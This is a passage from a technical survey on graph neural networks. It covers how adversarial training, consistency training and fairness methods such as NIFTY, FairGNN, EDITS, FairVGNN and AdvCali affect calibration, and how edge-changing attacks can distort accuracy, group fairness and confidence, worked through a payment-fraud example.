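In adversarial training, the developer searches for a damaging change within the budget, updates the model's weights to reduce the loss on the altered graph, and repeats. *Topology Attack and Defense for Graph Neural Networks* (2019) did this with edge changes and measured success by misclassification rate. The resulting GCN resisted three attacks, though robust models were harder to obtain with larger training budgets. *Graph Robustness Benchmark* (2021) also ranks defences by accuracy. On one of its leaderboards, a GAT with adversarial training ranks first and an ordinary GAT ranks tenth.

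Researchers judge adversarial training by accuracy, but it can also affect confidence directly. It trains the model on attacked graphs with the true labels, usually with NLL as the loss, which penalises confident errors. In the earlier example, the company's model had 94% confidence but only 75% accuracy on a set of accounts, a fifth of which were disguised fraudsters. If the training data had contained the same share of disguised fraudsters, minimising NLL would have pushed the confidence for accounts like those in the set towards 75%.

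That confidence is correct only if attacks are as common in use as they were in training. If no fraudster attacks, the model is right 94% of the time at 75% confidence, making it underconfident by 19 percentage points. Adversarial training makes underconfidence likely because it trains on the worst change the developer can find, while most real accounts are unaltered.

### Evidence from image models

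Experiments on image classifiers suggest that adversarial training reduces overconfidence. *Robust Models are less Over-Confident* (Grabinski, Gavrikov and colleagues, 2022) found that adversarially trained classifiers were much less overconfident than ordinary ones, even on unattacked images. Design choices such as the activation function also strongly influenced confidence.

Qin, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Calibration through the Relationship with Adversarial Robustness*, found that a classifier's confidence was less reliable on images that were easy to attack. They improved calibration by adjusting label smoothing to give the most easily attacked images softer training targets. This is evidence that robustness and calibration are linked, but their method is not ordinary adversarial training.

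The same effect could occur in GNNs, since NLL penalises confident errors on graphs too, but the benefit may be smaller. Ordinary image classifiers are overconfident, so lowering their confidence improves their calibration even without an attack. Shallow GNNs are usually underconfident, so lowering their confidence would make their calibration worse on a clean graph, even if it helped under attack.

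GNNs also often train on very few labels. With 20 labels per class, Cora has only 140 labelled papers. A GNN may classify nearly all of them correctly even on the altered graphs. The loss then has few confident errors to penalise, and the GNN can lower it further by enlarging its logits. An image model with tens of thousands of labelled examples is less likely to reach that point under attack.

Most attacks on images change the pixels so little that a person can still recognise the object. The evidence for the right class remains, so an ideal classifier could stay correct and confident. An attack on a graph, however, can delete the edges that held the evidence, and then even an ideal model should become less confident.

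### Consistency training

Consistency training makes altered copies of a graph and penalises differences between the model's outputs on the original and on the copies. The penalty needs no labels, so it can use every node.

Suppose a model wrongly calls an account legitimate with 95% confidence, and one copy of the graph is missing half of the account's edges. A squared penalty on the difference in confidence is 0.04 if the model drops to 75% on this copy, and zero if it stays at 95%. Because the penalty does not depend on the true label, it discourages the model from lowering its confidence when it has less evidence, whether its prediction is right or wrong.

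An exception arises when accounts with different scores on the full graph look identical on a copy that has lost some edges. Suppose there are 100 such accounts, and on the full graph the model gives 75 of them a fraud score of 0.05 and the other 25 a score of 0.95. On the copy it has to give all 100 the same score. If the scores on the full graph stay fixed, the total squared penalty is smallest when that shared score is their average, 0.275. The model then calls every account legitimate with a confidence of 0.725, which is the right confidence if the original scores were calibrated.

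Consistency training can lower confidence only when the damage done to the graph in training makes different nodes hard to tell apart. Randomly deleting edges does not train the model to handle a fraudster who adds carefully chosen payments. If those payments make the fraudster's account look like an ordinary legitimate one, the model will classify it as legitimate with the same confidence. Methods that combine several views can instead use disagreement between the views as a sign of uncertainty.

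### NIFTY's similarity loss

NIFTY, from Agarwal, Lakkaraju and Zitnik (2021), in *Towards a Unified Framework for Fair and Stable Graph Representation Learning*, uses consistency training for both robustness and fairness. It alters the graph in three ways during training:

- It adds random noise to some of the node features.
- It deletes a small random share of the edges.
- It switches the sensitive attribute, such as gender, to its other value. This copy is a counterfactual, since it represents the same person with a different gender.

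The similarity loss compares each node's representation $z_u$ on the original graph with its representation $\tilde{z}_u$ on an altered copy:

$$\mathcal{L}_s = \mathbb{E}_u\left[\tfrac{1}{2}\Big(D\big(t(z_u), \text{sg}(\tilde{z}_u)\big) + D\big(t(\tilde{z}_u), \text{sg}(z_u)\big)\Big)\right]$$

$D$ is the cosine distance, which measures the angle between two vectors. The function $t$ is an extra layer that transforms one representation before the comparison, and $\text{sg}$ means that the training step treats the other one as a constant. The full objective adds an ordinary classification loss $\mathcal{L}_c$:

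$$\min \; \mathbb{E}_u\big[(1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{L}_c\big] + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_s$$

Agarwal and colleagues set $\lambda = 0.6$, which gives more weight to similarity than to classification. The true labels enter only through $\mathcal{L}_c$, the NLL on the original graph, so no part of the objective compares confidence on a damaged copy with the true labels.

The cosine distance ignores the length of a vector, so confidence can still fall. If the extra layer leaves representations unchanged, and the final layer multiplies them by weights without adding a constant, halving the length of $\tilde{z}_u$ halves the gap between the logits. A gap of 1.4 becomes 0.7, and confidence drops from 0.80 to 0.67, but the similarity loss stays the same. NIFTY therefore allows the model to be less confident on a damaged graph, but does not encourage it.

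### NIFTY's weight normalisation

NIFTY also limits how strongly a node's own representation can affect the next layer. In its analysis, each layer has a weight matrix $W_a$ for the node itself and another, $W_n$, for its neighbours. NIFTY divides the first by its spectral norm, which is the most that the matrix can stretch any vector:

$$\tilde{W}_a^k = \frac{W_a^k}{\|W_a^k\|_2}$$

The purpose is to give the model a small Lipschitz constant, meaning a limit on how much its output can change for a given change in the input. Agarwal and colleagues state the limit as

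$$\|\text{ENC}(\tilde{u}) - \text{ENC}(u)\| \le \prod_{k=1}^{K} \|W_a^k\| \cdot \|\tilde{b}_u - b_u\|$$

where $\text{ENC}(u)$ is the final representation of node $u$, and $b_u$ lists its features and edges. After normalisation the product of the norms is 1.

This bound does not reliably cover structural attacks. The proof omits the change in the neighbours' contribution, on the grounds that training deletes very few edges. NIFTY also does not normalise $W_n$. The fraudster in the running example changes no features and adds eight edges, so the attack works entirely through the neighbours.

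Even a valid bound on how far an attack can move a representation would not solve the calibration problem. It would help prevent wrong predictions, but it would also limit how far confidence could fall when an attack destroys evidence.

### NIFTY's results

Agarwal and colleagues tested NIFTY on three graphs that connect people with similar records. The sensitive attribute is gender in German credit, which has 1,000 bank clients; race in recidivism, which has 18,876 defendants released on bail; and age in credit default, which has 30,000 cardholders.

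They used the parity and equal opportunity gaps and four other measures. AUROC is the chance that a random positive node has a higher score than a random negative one. F1 combines the share of positive predictions that are correct with the share of positive nodes that the model finds. Unfairness is the share of predictions that change when the sensitive attribute changes, and instability is the share that change when random noise is added to the features. The table gives each result in percent, first for a GCN and then for the same GCN with NIFTY.

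| Measure | German credit | Recidivism | Credit default |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 74.0 → 70.3 | 86.5 → 81.4 | 73.0 → 71.9 |
| F1 | 80.1 → 82.0 | 77.5 → 69.2 | 82.0 → 82.0 |
| Unfairness | 21.4 → 1.1 | 9.0 → 0.8 | 2.0 → 0.6 |
| Instability | 11.8 → 4.5 | 22.0 → 13.3 | 5.6 → 1.0 |
| Statistical parity gap | 41.9 → 15.1 | 8.5 → 3.2 | 10.8 → 12.4 |
| Equal opportunity gap | 31.1 → 12.6 | 5.9 → 3.0 | 8.7 → 10.1 |

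Across five GNN designs, NIFTY reduced unfairness by 92% and instability by 61% on average. Agarwal and colleagues say it did so without sacrificing predictive performance, but F1 on the recidivism graph fell by eight points for the GCN and twelve for another design. Both group gaps also grew slightly for the GCN on the credit default graph.

Most of the loss in F1 seems to come from weight normalisation. On the recidivism graph, the similarity loss alone gave an F1 of 76.2% and an instability of 14.0%. Adding normalisation lowered F1 to 69.2% but reduced instability only to 13.3%. The results with the similarity loss alone varied a lot between runs, so the size of this difference is uncertain.

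A poor model can also easily have low instability. In the German credit data, 700 of the 1,000 clients are good risks, so a model that calls everyone a good risk would have an F1 of about 82%. It would also have no unfairness, instability or group gaps. NIFTY's GCN is better than that, since its AUROC of 70% shows that it can partly tell good risks from bad ones, but a reader could not tell this from F1 and instability alone.

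None of the six measures compares confidence with accuracy. Five use only the predicted classes, and AUROC uses only the order of the scores. Multiplying every logit by ten would leave all six results the same while pushing most predictions close to 100% confidence. The instability test counts a wrong prediction as stable if it stays the same after noise is added. Because that noise is random and affects only the features, the test cannot show how NIFTY would respond to an attacker who chooses which edges to change.

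### Training for robustness and fairness together

Two newer methods train on the worst case within a set of possible conditions. *Stable Fair Graph Representation Learning with Lipschitz Constraint* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) presents one of them, SFG, which builds on debiasing methods that mask features revealing a sensitive attribute. These masks vary during training, which makes the results unstable. SFG limits the effect of that variation with a tighter Lipschitz bound, so "stable" in its name refers to stability under changing masks, not under attacks on the graph.

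SFG also changes the training loss. For each masked version of the data, the conference slides for *Stable Fair Graph Representation Learning with Lipschitz Constraint* give a loss of the form

$$C\,\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[\max(\ell - \eta,\, 0)^2\big]\Big)^{1/2} + \eta$$

where $\ell$ is the loss on one node, $\eta$ is a threshold and $C$ is a constant. Nodes with a loss below the threshold drop out, and the square gives extra weight to those far above it.

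If $\ell$ is NLL, this form penalises confident errors heavily. With a threshold of 1 in a two-class task, a wrong prediction at 99% confidence has a loss of 4.6 and adds 13 to the sum over nodes. A wrong prediction at 80% has a loss of 1.6 and adds only 0.37, and a correct one at 80% adds nothing. Because correct predictions are dropped, enlarging their logits no longer lowers the loss. SFG could therefore reduce overconfidence, although Chen, Wu and colleagues introduced the loss to stabilise training, and they emphasise its fairness and utility.

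DICT, presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026 in *Uncertainty-Constrained Trustworthiness for Graph Learning*, applies the worst-case idea to changes in edges, features and labels:

$$\min_\theta \; \sup_{Q \in \mathcal{U}} \; \mathbb{E}_{Q}\big[\ell(f_\theta)\big]$$

$\mathcal{U}$ is a set of data distributions close to the observed one, and DICT also expresses fairness as such a set. Suppose a model is right about 80% of a group of similar accounts, but only 70% under the worst distribution in the set. If the loss is NLL, the best confidence for the worst case is 70%. This matches the model's accuracy under the worst attack but is ten percentage points too low without an attack. This objective therefore favours lower confidence, unlike a consistency penalty.

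DICT cannot minimise the worst case directly because the set contains infinitely many distributions, so it uses a simpler objective that penalises models for being too sensitive to small changes. In a linear model, such a penalty shrinks the weights and so lowers confidence in every prediction, whether right or wrong. This would improve the calibration of an overconfident model but worsen that of an underconfident one.

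Only measurements could settle this for either method. The SFG abstract reports results on fairness and utility, and the DICT abstract reports results on robustness and fairness, but neither mentions calibration.

### What researchers have measured

*On the Safety of Graph Representation Learning* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents GRL-Safety, a broader benchmark with the same gap. It covers twelve methods and 25 datasets, and tests how well methods handle corrupted data, changes between training and use, and rare classes, as well as their fairness and the quality of their explanations. Guo, Wang and colleagues state that calibration and attacks adapted to a particular model are outside its scope.

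The corruption tests measure accuracy after adding random noise to features or deleting random edges. On four graphs, deleting half the edges lowered a GAT's accuracy by only 1.5 points on average. That is reassuring about missing data, but an attacker would choose the edges that matter most.

GRL-Safety uses confidence to test explanations. It masks the edges that an explanation marks as important and measures how far confidence drops. The drop shows whether those edges influenced the prediction, but not whether the original confidence was justified.

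Its fairness results suggest that calibration would be worth measuring. On WikiCS, a graph of Wikipedia articles, one method was 14.6 points more accurate on the nodes with the most connections than on those with the fewest. If its average confidence were the same for both groups, it would differ from accuracy by at least 7.3 points in at least one group.

Few studies report ECE or the Brier score for defended GNNs under attack. The closest evidence comes from *The Confidence Trap* (Dang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which reports ECE under attack for GCNs with nine calibration methods and calls the robustness of calibrated GNNs largely unexplored. These GCNs had no defence such as edge removal or adversarial training, and the attacks aimed to change confidence without changing predictions. The results therefore cannot show how confident a defended model is in the errors that an ordinary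 attack causes.

Attacks may make some defended GNNs look better calibrated. Suppose a shallow GNN has an accuracy of 83% and a mean confidence of 70%. An attack lowers its accuracy to 75% but leaves its mean confidence unchanged. The gap between accuracy and confidence shrinks from 13 points to 5, and ECE may fall too, even though the model now makes 80 more errors per 1,000 predictions. A test of a defence should therefore also count the errors above the confidence level at which people would act on a prediction.

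## Fairness methods and calibration within groups

Researchers who design fair GNNs also judge them mostly by predicted classes, so their tests can miss errors in confidence. If fairness requires two groups of accounts to have the same average fraud score, but fraud is more common in one group, no model can meet that requirement and be calibrated in each group.

### How message passing amplifies group differences

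Suppose half the accounts in each group have a dispute share of 0.8 and half have 0.2, so both groups average 0.5. The accounts in group A with a share of 0.8 trade only with each other, and so do the accounts in group B with a share of 0.2. The remaining accounts trade with the other group, and averaging brings them all to 0.5. After one round of message passing, group A averages 0.65 and group B averages 0.35, although the original feature had the same distribution in both groups.

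Dong, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *EDITS*, produced this effect with 1,000 simulated people. They drew men's and women's features from the same distribution, then put the men with the highest values and the women with the lowest values into separate communities. After message passing, the two groups' features differed. When they instead gave the groups different features and added edges at random, message passing reduced the difference. The pattern of connections therefore determines whether message passing increases or reduces bias.

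Wang, Zhao and colleagues worked out the case in which edges depend only on group membership. Let $\chi$ be the share of nodes in each average that belong to the node's own group, and let $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$ be the groups' mean features. After one round of averaging, the difference between the means is

$$(2\chi - 1)(\mu_A - \mu_B)$$

With $\chi = 0.8$, the difference between the groups shrinks to 60% of its original size. This does not necessarily mean less bias, because averaging also makes the nodes within each group more alike. If each average covers ten nodes with independent features, the spread within a group shrinks to about 32% of its original size. Relative to that spread, the difference between the groups nearly doubles, so a classifier can tell them apart more easily.

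Message passing can also turn a harmless feature into a proxy for the sensitive attribute. In the German credit data, one feature was almost unrelated to gender at first but strongly correlated with it after several rounds. Wang, Zhao and colleagues removed the four features most correlated with gender. The GCN's parity gap fell from 35 points to 11 when they ranked the features before message passing, and to 8 when they ranked them afterwards. On the credit default graph, where the correlations hardly changed, both rankings reduced the gap from 12.9 points to 12.0.

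### FairGNN, EDITS and FairVGNN

FairGNN, from *Say No to the Discrimination* (Dai and Wang, 2020), trains a GNN against an adversary, a second network that tries to guess each node's group from its representation. The GNN learns representations that make this guess fail. Because companies often know the sensitive attribute of only some people, a third network estimates the missing values. FairGNN also penalises the covariance between the group and the score. If a share $q$ of the nodes belongs to group 1 and the groups are known exactly, this covariance is

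$$\text{Cov}(s, \hat{p}) = q(1-q)\,(\bar{p}_1 - \bar{p}_0)$$

where $\bar{p}_1$ and $\bar{p}_0$ are the groups' average scores. The penalty is therefore zero only when the averages are equal.

EDITS changes the data before anyone trains a GNN on them. It measures how much a feature differs between groups by the Wasserstein distance, which is the average distance that one group's values would have to move to match the other's. It then looks for edited features $\tilde{X}$ and edges $\tilde{A}$ that make this distance small:

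$$\min_{\tilde{X}, \tilde{A}} \; \frac{1}{M} \sum_{m=1}^{M} W(P_{0,m}, P_{1,m})$$

Here $M$ is the number of features, and $P_{s,m}$ describes the values of feature $m$ in group $s$, before message passing and after each of several rounds. Penalties keep the edited data close to the original. EDITS can scale a feature down, remove it, or add and delete edges. It does not use the class labels, so it cannot account for real differences between groups in base rate, the share of a group that belongs to the positive class.

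FairVGNN, from Wang, Zhao and colleagues, learns a probability of hiding each feature. An adversary estimates the probability $d(h_i)$ that node $i$ belongs to group 1, using its representation $h_i$ after message passing, so FairVGNN can also catch features that only become informative about the group at that stage. The choice of features minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_i\big[(d(h_i) - 0.5)^2\big] + \alpha\,\|m - \mathbf{1}\|^2$$

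where $m$ has a 1 for each feature kept and a 0 for each feature hidden. The first term is smallest when the adversary can only guess, and the second discourages hiding too much. FairVGNN also limits the first-layer weights of features that it often hides.

Wang, Zhao and colleagues prove that with $\alpha = 0$ the best solution has no parity gap. At that solution the representations have the same distribution in both groups, so the scores do too, and the groups' average scores are equal.

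None of these methods has a term for calibration within groups. FairGNN and FairVGNN include a classification loss, NLL, which favors accurate probabilities, but their fairness terms conflict with this loss when base rates differ between groups. With EDITS, NLL is used only when a developer trains a GNN on the edited data. If the edited data contain no information about group membership, the GNN can be calibrated over all accounts while its scores are too low for one group and too high for the other.

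### What the tests of these methods measure

Dong and colleagues evaluated EDITS using AUROC, F1 and the gaps in parity and equal opportunity. Dai and Wang used accuracy, AUROC and the same two gaps, and Wang, Zhao and colleagues used all five measures. *FairGSE* (2025), which presents a newer method designed to avoid high false positive rates, still measures group fairness by these two gaps. Published tests of fair GNNs do not seem to include ECE by sensitive attribute.

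Wang, Zhao and colleagues compared the three methods on the same graphs. The table shows a GCN's accuracy in percent and its parity gap in percentage points.

| Method | German credit: accuracy | Gap | Recidivism: accuracy | Gap | Credit default: accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.4 | 35.2 | 84.6 | 7.4 | 73.7 | 12.9 |
| FairGNN | 69.7 | 3.5 | 82.9 | 6.9 | 73.4 | 12.6 |
| EDITS | 71.6 | 4.1 | 84.5 | 6.6 | 73.5 | 10.9 |
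| FairVGNN | 70.2 | 1.7 | 84.7 | 6.5 | 78.0 | 5.0 |

All three methods nearly close the parity gap on German credit. But FairGNN and FairVGNN have an accuracy of about 70% and an F1 of about 82% on this dataset, no better than a model that predicts every client is a good risk. FairVGNN's AUROC of 72% shows that its scores still separate good risks from bad ones, so the two groups could have quite different average scores even though their predictions are nearly identical. A small parity gap is therefore weak evidence that average scores are equal.

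The improvements were much smaller on the recidivism graph, where no method reduced the gap by even one point. FairVGNN did better on credit default, but its gap there varied by about five points between runs.

### Why equal average scores conflict with calibration

If the fraud score is calibrated within group $s$, it matches the rate of fraud at every level, so averaging over the group gives

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat{p} \mid s] = P(y = 1 \mid s) = \mu_s$$

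where $\mu_s$ is the group's base rate. A calibrated model must therefore give each group an average score equal to its base rate. If both groups have the same average score $m$ instead, the errors in the two averages add up to

$$|m - \mu_A| + |m - \mu_B| \;\ge\; |\mu_A - \mu_B|$$

If the base rates are 60% for group A and 40% for group B, giving both groups the same average score produces a total error of at least 20 percentage points. An average of 50% is off by 10 points for each group, while an average of 60% is right for group A and off by 20 points for group B. More data or a better GNN cannot remove this error, because it follows from the base rates alone.

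ECE can miss the error completely, even when it is computed within each group, because confidence can be calibrated when the score is not. In the table below, half of each group has a fraud score of 0.8 and half has 0.2.

| Group | Fraud score | Share actually fraudulent | Confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 90% | 0.80 | 90% |
| A | 0.2 | 30% | 0.80 | 70% |
| B | 0.8 | 70% | 0.80 | 70% |
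| B | 0.2 | 10% | 0.80 | 90% |

In both groups the confidence is always 0.80 and the accuracy is 80%, so ECE is zero in each. The parity gap is zero too. But a score of 0.8 means a 90% chance of fraud in group A and a 70% chance in group B. A test of group calibration should therefore also compare the score itself with the rate of fraud in each group.

Fitting one temperature per group would not fix these scores. Both of group A's scores need to rise, from 0.8 to 0.9 and from 0.2 to 0.3. A temperature moves both scores towards 0.5 or both away from it. Adding a constant to the group's fraud logit would bring the scores closer to these values, but it would also raise the group's average score back towards 60%, so the groups' averages would no longer be equal.

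### Equal errors lead to a similar conflict

A designer could drop the goal of equal averages over everyone and instead require the two groups to have equal average scores among honest accounts and, separately, among fraudulent accounts. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved that no scoring method can meet both requirements and be calibrated within each group unless base rates are equal or prediction is perfect. They also showed that approximately meeting all three conditions requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction.

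Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017), in *On Fairness and Calibration*, give a short proof. Let $a$ be the average fraud score of a group's honest accounts, and $b$ the average amount by which its fraudulent accounts' scores fall short of 1. Since a calibrated group's average score equals its base rate,

$$\mu = \mu(1-b) + (1-\mu)\,a, \quad \text{so} \quad b = \frac{1-\mu}{\mu}\,a$$

In the group with a base rate of 60%, $b$ is two thirds of $a$, and in the group with a base rate of 40%, it is one and a half times $a$. The groups can have the same $a$ and the same $b$ only if both values are zero, which means the model never makes an error.

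The next table shows calibrated scores for 200 accounts in each group.

| Fraud score | Accounts in A | Fraudulent | Accounts in B | Fraudulent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 100 | 90 | 50 | 45 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 25 | 50 | 25 |
| 0.1 | 50 | 5 | 100 | 10 |

Honest accounts have an average score of 0.33 in group A and 0.22 in group B. The dispute over COMPAS, a tool for estimating whether a defendant will be arrested again, followed this pattern. As Kleinberg and colleagues recount, critics found that its errors overstated the risk of Black defendants more often, and later analyses found it equally well calibrated for Black and white defendants, which is compatible with the critics' finding.

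A similar limit applies to yes-or-no predictions, as Chouldechova showed in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017). Let $v$ be the share of flagged accounts that are fraudulent and $r$ the share of fraud that the model catches. The share of honest accounts that it flags is then

$$\frac{\mu}{1-\mu} \cdot \frac{1-v}{v} \cdot r$$

If $v$ and $r$ are the same in both groups, an honest account in group A is 2.25 times as likely to be flagged as one in group B.

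Calibration still allows one of the two error averages to be equal across groups. Pleiss and colleagues proved that the best way to do this is to withhold information about the group with the lower error. To raise the average score of honest accounts in group B from 0.22 to 0.33, the company would have to replace the scores of a random 59% of that group's accounts with the base rate, 0.4. Pleiss and colleagues find this unsatisfactory and suggest that choosing between calibration and equal error rates may be better.

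### What escapes the conflict

The company can flag both groups at the same rate and keep its scores calibrated if it uses a different threshold for each group. In the example with 200 accounts per group, a threshold of 0.7 flags 100 accounts in group A but only 50 in group B. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 for group B alone raises its number to 100. The parity gap is then zero, and the scores are still calibrated because they have not changed.

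A drawback of this parity is that an account with a score of 0.5 gets flagged in group B but not in group A. The company also has to know each account's group to apply the rule. Among the flagged accounts, 10 in group A and 30 in group B are honest.

NIFTY aims to keep predictions the same when the sensitive attribute changes, which does not require equal averages either. A model could ignore the group and score accounts by their dispute shares. If accounts in group A have higher dispute shares, their average score will be higher, but changing an account's recorded group will not change its score. Such a model can be calibrated within both groups if accounts with the same features are equally likely to be fraudulent in each. Otherwise, its scores will be too low for one group and too high for the other.

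### Base rates that record past bias

One argument for equal average scores is that the labels may be biased. Dai and Wang note that training data often contain historical bias, which a GNN then learns. Suppose 60% of accounts in each group are fraudulent, but analysts have investigated group B less and missed a third of its fraud. The recorded base rates are then 60% for group A and 40% for group B. A model calibrated to these labels would score group B 20 points too low on average, while a model that averaged 60% for both groups would match the true rates. ECE cannot reveal this error because it uses the same labels.

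The problem also affects risk tools for courts. Kleinberg and colleagues define recidivism as a future arrest, so more policing of a group can raise its recorded base rate even if its members do not commit more crimes.

This reply weakens the case for calibrating to recorded labels, but it does not show that equal averages are right. They are right only if the true base rates are equal and the shared average matches them. In this example, an average score of 50% for both groups would be ten points too low. The company could estimate the true rates by thoroughly investigating a random sample of accounts from each group.

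### Groups far from the labelled nodes

Which nodes have labels matters as well as whether the labels are right. Ma, Deng and Mei (2021), in *Subgroup Generalization and Fairness of Graph Neural Networks*, derived an upper bound on a GNN's error in any subgroup of nodes. The bound grows with the subgroup's distance from the labelled training nodes:

$$\epsilon_m = \max_{j \in V_m} \; \min_{i \in V_0} \; \|g_i - g_j\|$$

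$V_m$ is the subgroup, $V_0$ is the set of training nodes, and $g_i$ is node $i$'s features averaged over its neighbourhood. The formula measures the distance from each member of the subgroup to its most similar training node, then takes the largest of these distances.

An upper bound cannot prove that a distant group does worse, so Ma and colleagues also tested this by training four GNN designs on Cora, Citeseer and Pubmed with 20 labels per class. They split the test nodes into five equal groups by distance. Accuracy fell with distance in every case except one design on Cora. Accuracy showed no consistent trend when they split the nodes by degree or other centrality measures.

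If the payment company has labelled mostly accounts from group A, accounts in group B will probably be further from the training nodes, and the model will be less accurate for them. Ma and colleagues did not measure confidence, but group B would become overconfident if its confidence did not fall along with its accuracy. This happened with the distant Amazon products that stayed overconfident after temperature scaling.

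### AdvCali

*Enhance GNNs with Reliable Confidence Estimation via Adversarial Calibration Learning* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces AdvCali, a method for reducing calibration errors within groups, which existing calibrators can worsen. On Pubmed, a two-layer GCN was underconfident overall, but its most confident predictions were overconfident among the quarter of nodes with the most connections. The existing calibrators tested raised confidence both overall and in these overconfident predictions. GATS cut overall ECE from 4.97% to 1.22%, but raised it on the high-degree nodes from 1.60% to 4.44%. Because these nodes are a quarter of the total, they could account for 1.11 of the remaining 1.22 percentage points.

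A developer may not know in advance which groups have this problem, so AdvCali learns to find them. It combines a calibrator, such as GATS, with a group detector. The detector is a two-layer GIN that takes the calibrated logits and the edges as input. It gives each node a weight for each of $K$ groups, and a node's weights add up to one. The group loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{group}} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{n_k}{N}\,\big(\text{acc}_k - \text{conf}_k\big)^2$$

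where $n_k$ is the total weight in group $k$, $N$ is the number of nodes, and $\text{acc}_k$ and $\text{conf}_k$ are weighted averages of accuracy and confidence, based on labelled nodes. Unlike ordinary ECE, this loss changes smoothly with the temperatures, so the calibrator can learn from it directly. The full objective is

$$\min_{\theta_c} \; \max_{\theta_g} \; \mathcal{L}_{\text{NLL}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{group}}$$

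where $\theta_c$ and $\theta_g$ are the parameters of the calibrator and the detector. In each round of training, the detector changes the groups to make the group loss as large as possible, and the calibrator then changes the temperatures to reduce the total.

If half of a group's nodes are overconfident by ten percentage points and half are underconfident by ten, the errors cancel and the group adds nothing to the loss. Splitting these nodes into two groups raises the loss to 0.01, so training pushes the detector to separate them, but it can only do so if their logits or edges differ. With few labelled nodes, the detector could also form groups around chance errors, and the calibrator would then fit noise.

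Wang, Zhang and colleagues tested AdvCali on eight graphs with 15% of the nodes labelled and averaged the results over five random splits. The table gives ECE in percent for some of these graphs, with GATS as AdvCali's calibrator.

| Graph | Nodes | No correction | GATS | AdvCali |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | all | 7.47 | 4.34 | 3.59 |
| Cora | high-degree | 7.50 | 7.03 | 6.16 |
| Pubmed | all | 4.97 | 1.22 | 1.10 |
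| Pubmed | high-degree | 1.60 | 4.44 | 2.57 |
| Amazon Photo | all | 2.01 | 1.63 | 1.56 |
| Amazon Photo | high-degree | 1.49 | 1.83 | 1.86 |
| Amazon Computer | all | 3.69 | 2.48 | 1.53 |
| Amazon Computer | high-degree | 2.25 | 3.18 | 2.78 |

AdvCali had the lowest overall ECE on all eight graphs, though its lead over the next best method was often smaller than the variation between runs. It also had the lowest average ECE by class on seven graphs. On high-degree nodes in Pubmed, it removed much of the harm that GATS did, but calibration was still worse than with no correction. The same was true on the two Amazon graphs.

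Further tests suggest that the detector finds relevant groups. On Pubmed and Amazon Computer, where high-degree nodes were the problem, its groups differed more in node degree as training went on. On Cora, it grouped the nodes of a badly calibrated class. Overall ECE on Cora and Citeseer also got worse when Wang, Zhang and colleagues removed the group loss or trained the detector to minimise it.

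These groups are structural rather than demographic, defined by degree, class and densely connected parts of a graph, and the experiments use citation, co-author and product data. Zhuang and colleagues likewise describe similar calibration across degree groups as a form of fairness, and they measure it by the variance of the groups' calibration errors. That variance can be zero when every group is equally badly calibrated. Neither study shows whether confidence is equally reliable for women and men.

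A developer who knows the sensitive attribute could use it to define the groups in AdvCali's loss. This would not change the parity gap, because temperatures do not change predicted classes. But the loss compares confidence with accuracy, so it would be zero for the two groups where a score of 0.8 meant a 90% chance of fraud in one and 70% in the other. The developer would need a version of the loss that compares the average score with the base rate.

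### Attacks on fairness

An attacker can also create bias by adding edges between groups. Suppose an honest account in group A has a dispute share of 0.1, and the average over it and its three trading partners is 0.35. A fraudulent account in group B has a share of 0.9, and the average over it and its own three partners is 0.42. The model from the earlier examples classifies both correctly. A single payment between them changes both predictions:

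| Account | Before the payment | After the payment |
|---|---|---|
| Honest, group A | legitimate, 0.59 | fraud, 0.60 |
| Fraudulent, group B | fraud, 0.53 | legitimate, 0.58 |

If each group has 100 accounts and the model initially flags equal numbers in both, 20 such payments between different pairs create a parity gap of 40 percentage points. The total number of flagged accounts stays the same, so a company that watches only the total will miss the gap. Fraudsters can make these payments from their own accounts, and may create the gap unintentionally while trying to disguise their fraud.

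This is compatible with the formula from Wang, Zhao and colleagues, in which more links between groups make the groups' features more alike. The formula assumes that neighbours are typical members of their groups, and an attacker can choose atypical ones.

Most fair GNNs assume that the sensitive attribute is available for everyone. *Fair Graph Learning with Limited Sensitive Attribute Information* (Wang, Yang and colleagues) calls this assumption often impractical because of privacy concerns and the risk of discrimination. Developers therefore often fill in missing values with estimates. *Fair Graph Machine Learning Under Adversarial Missingness Processes* (Lina and Silva, 2026) shows that these estimates can make a model look fairer than it is when an adversarial process determines which values are missing.

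For example, suppose a model flags 40 of 100 accounts in group A and 20 of 100 in group B, a parity gap of 20 points. If 15 of the flagged accounts in group A hide their group and the company wrongly assigns them to group B, the measured rates are 25 of 85 and 35 of 115, a gap of about one point.

Lina and Silva's method, Better Fair than Sorry (BFtS), fills in missing attributes with the values that make fairness hardest to achieve. Two adversarial networks find these values together, and the GNN learns to minimise the resulting bias. In experiments on synthetic and real data, BFtS often achieved a better trade-off between fairness and accuracy than existing methods.

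Hidden attributes can distort group calibration in the same way. Suppose the model flags all 40 accounts in group A with 90% confidence, but the 15 that hid their group are honest and the other 25 are not. The model is right about 25 of the 40, or 63%, so it is overconfident by 27 points. But only those 25 are still recorded in group A, so its measured accuracy for the group is 100% and it appears underconfident by 10 points.

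## Attacks that change confidence and leave the prediction alone

Attacks on accuracy or fairness change predicted classes, so a company that later learns the true labels can find the damage in its error rates or in the gaps between groups. A calibration attack changes only confidence, which leaves both measures unchanged.

Suppose a fraudulent account and its three trading partners all have a dispute share of 0.9. The model from the earlier examples predicts fraud with a confidence of 0.97, and the company automatically freezes accounts above 0.95. The owner then pays accounts with no disputes.

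| New payments | Average dispute share | Prediction | Company's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | fraud, 0.97 | freezes the account |
| 1 | 0.72 | fraud, 0.90 | asks an analyst |
| 2 | 0.60 | fraud, 0.80 | asks an analyst |
| 4 | 0.45 | fraud, 0.59 | asks an analyst |
| 5 | 0.40 | tie | asks an analyst |

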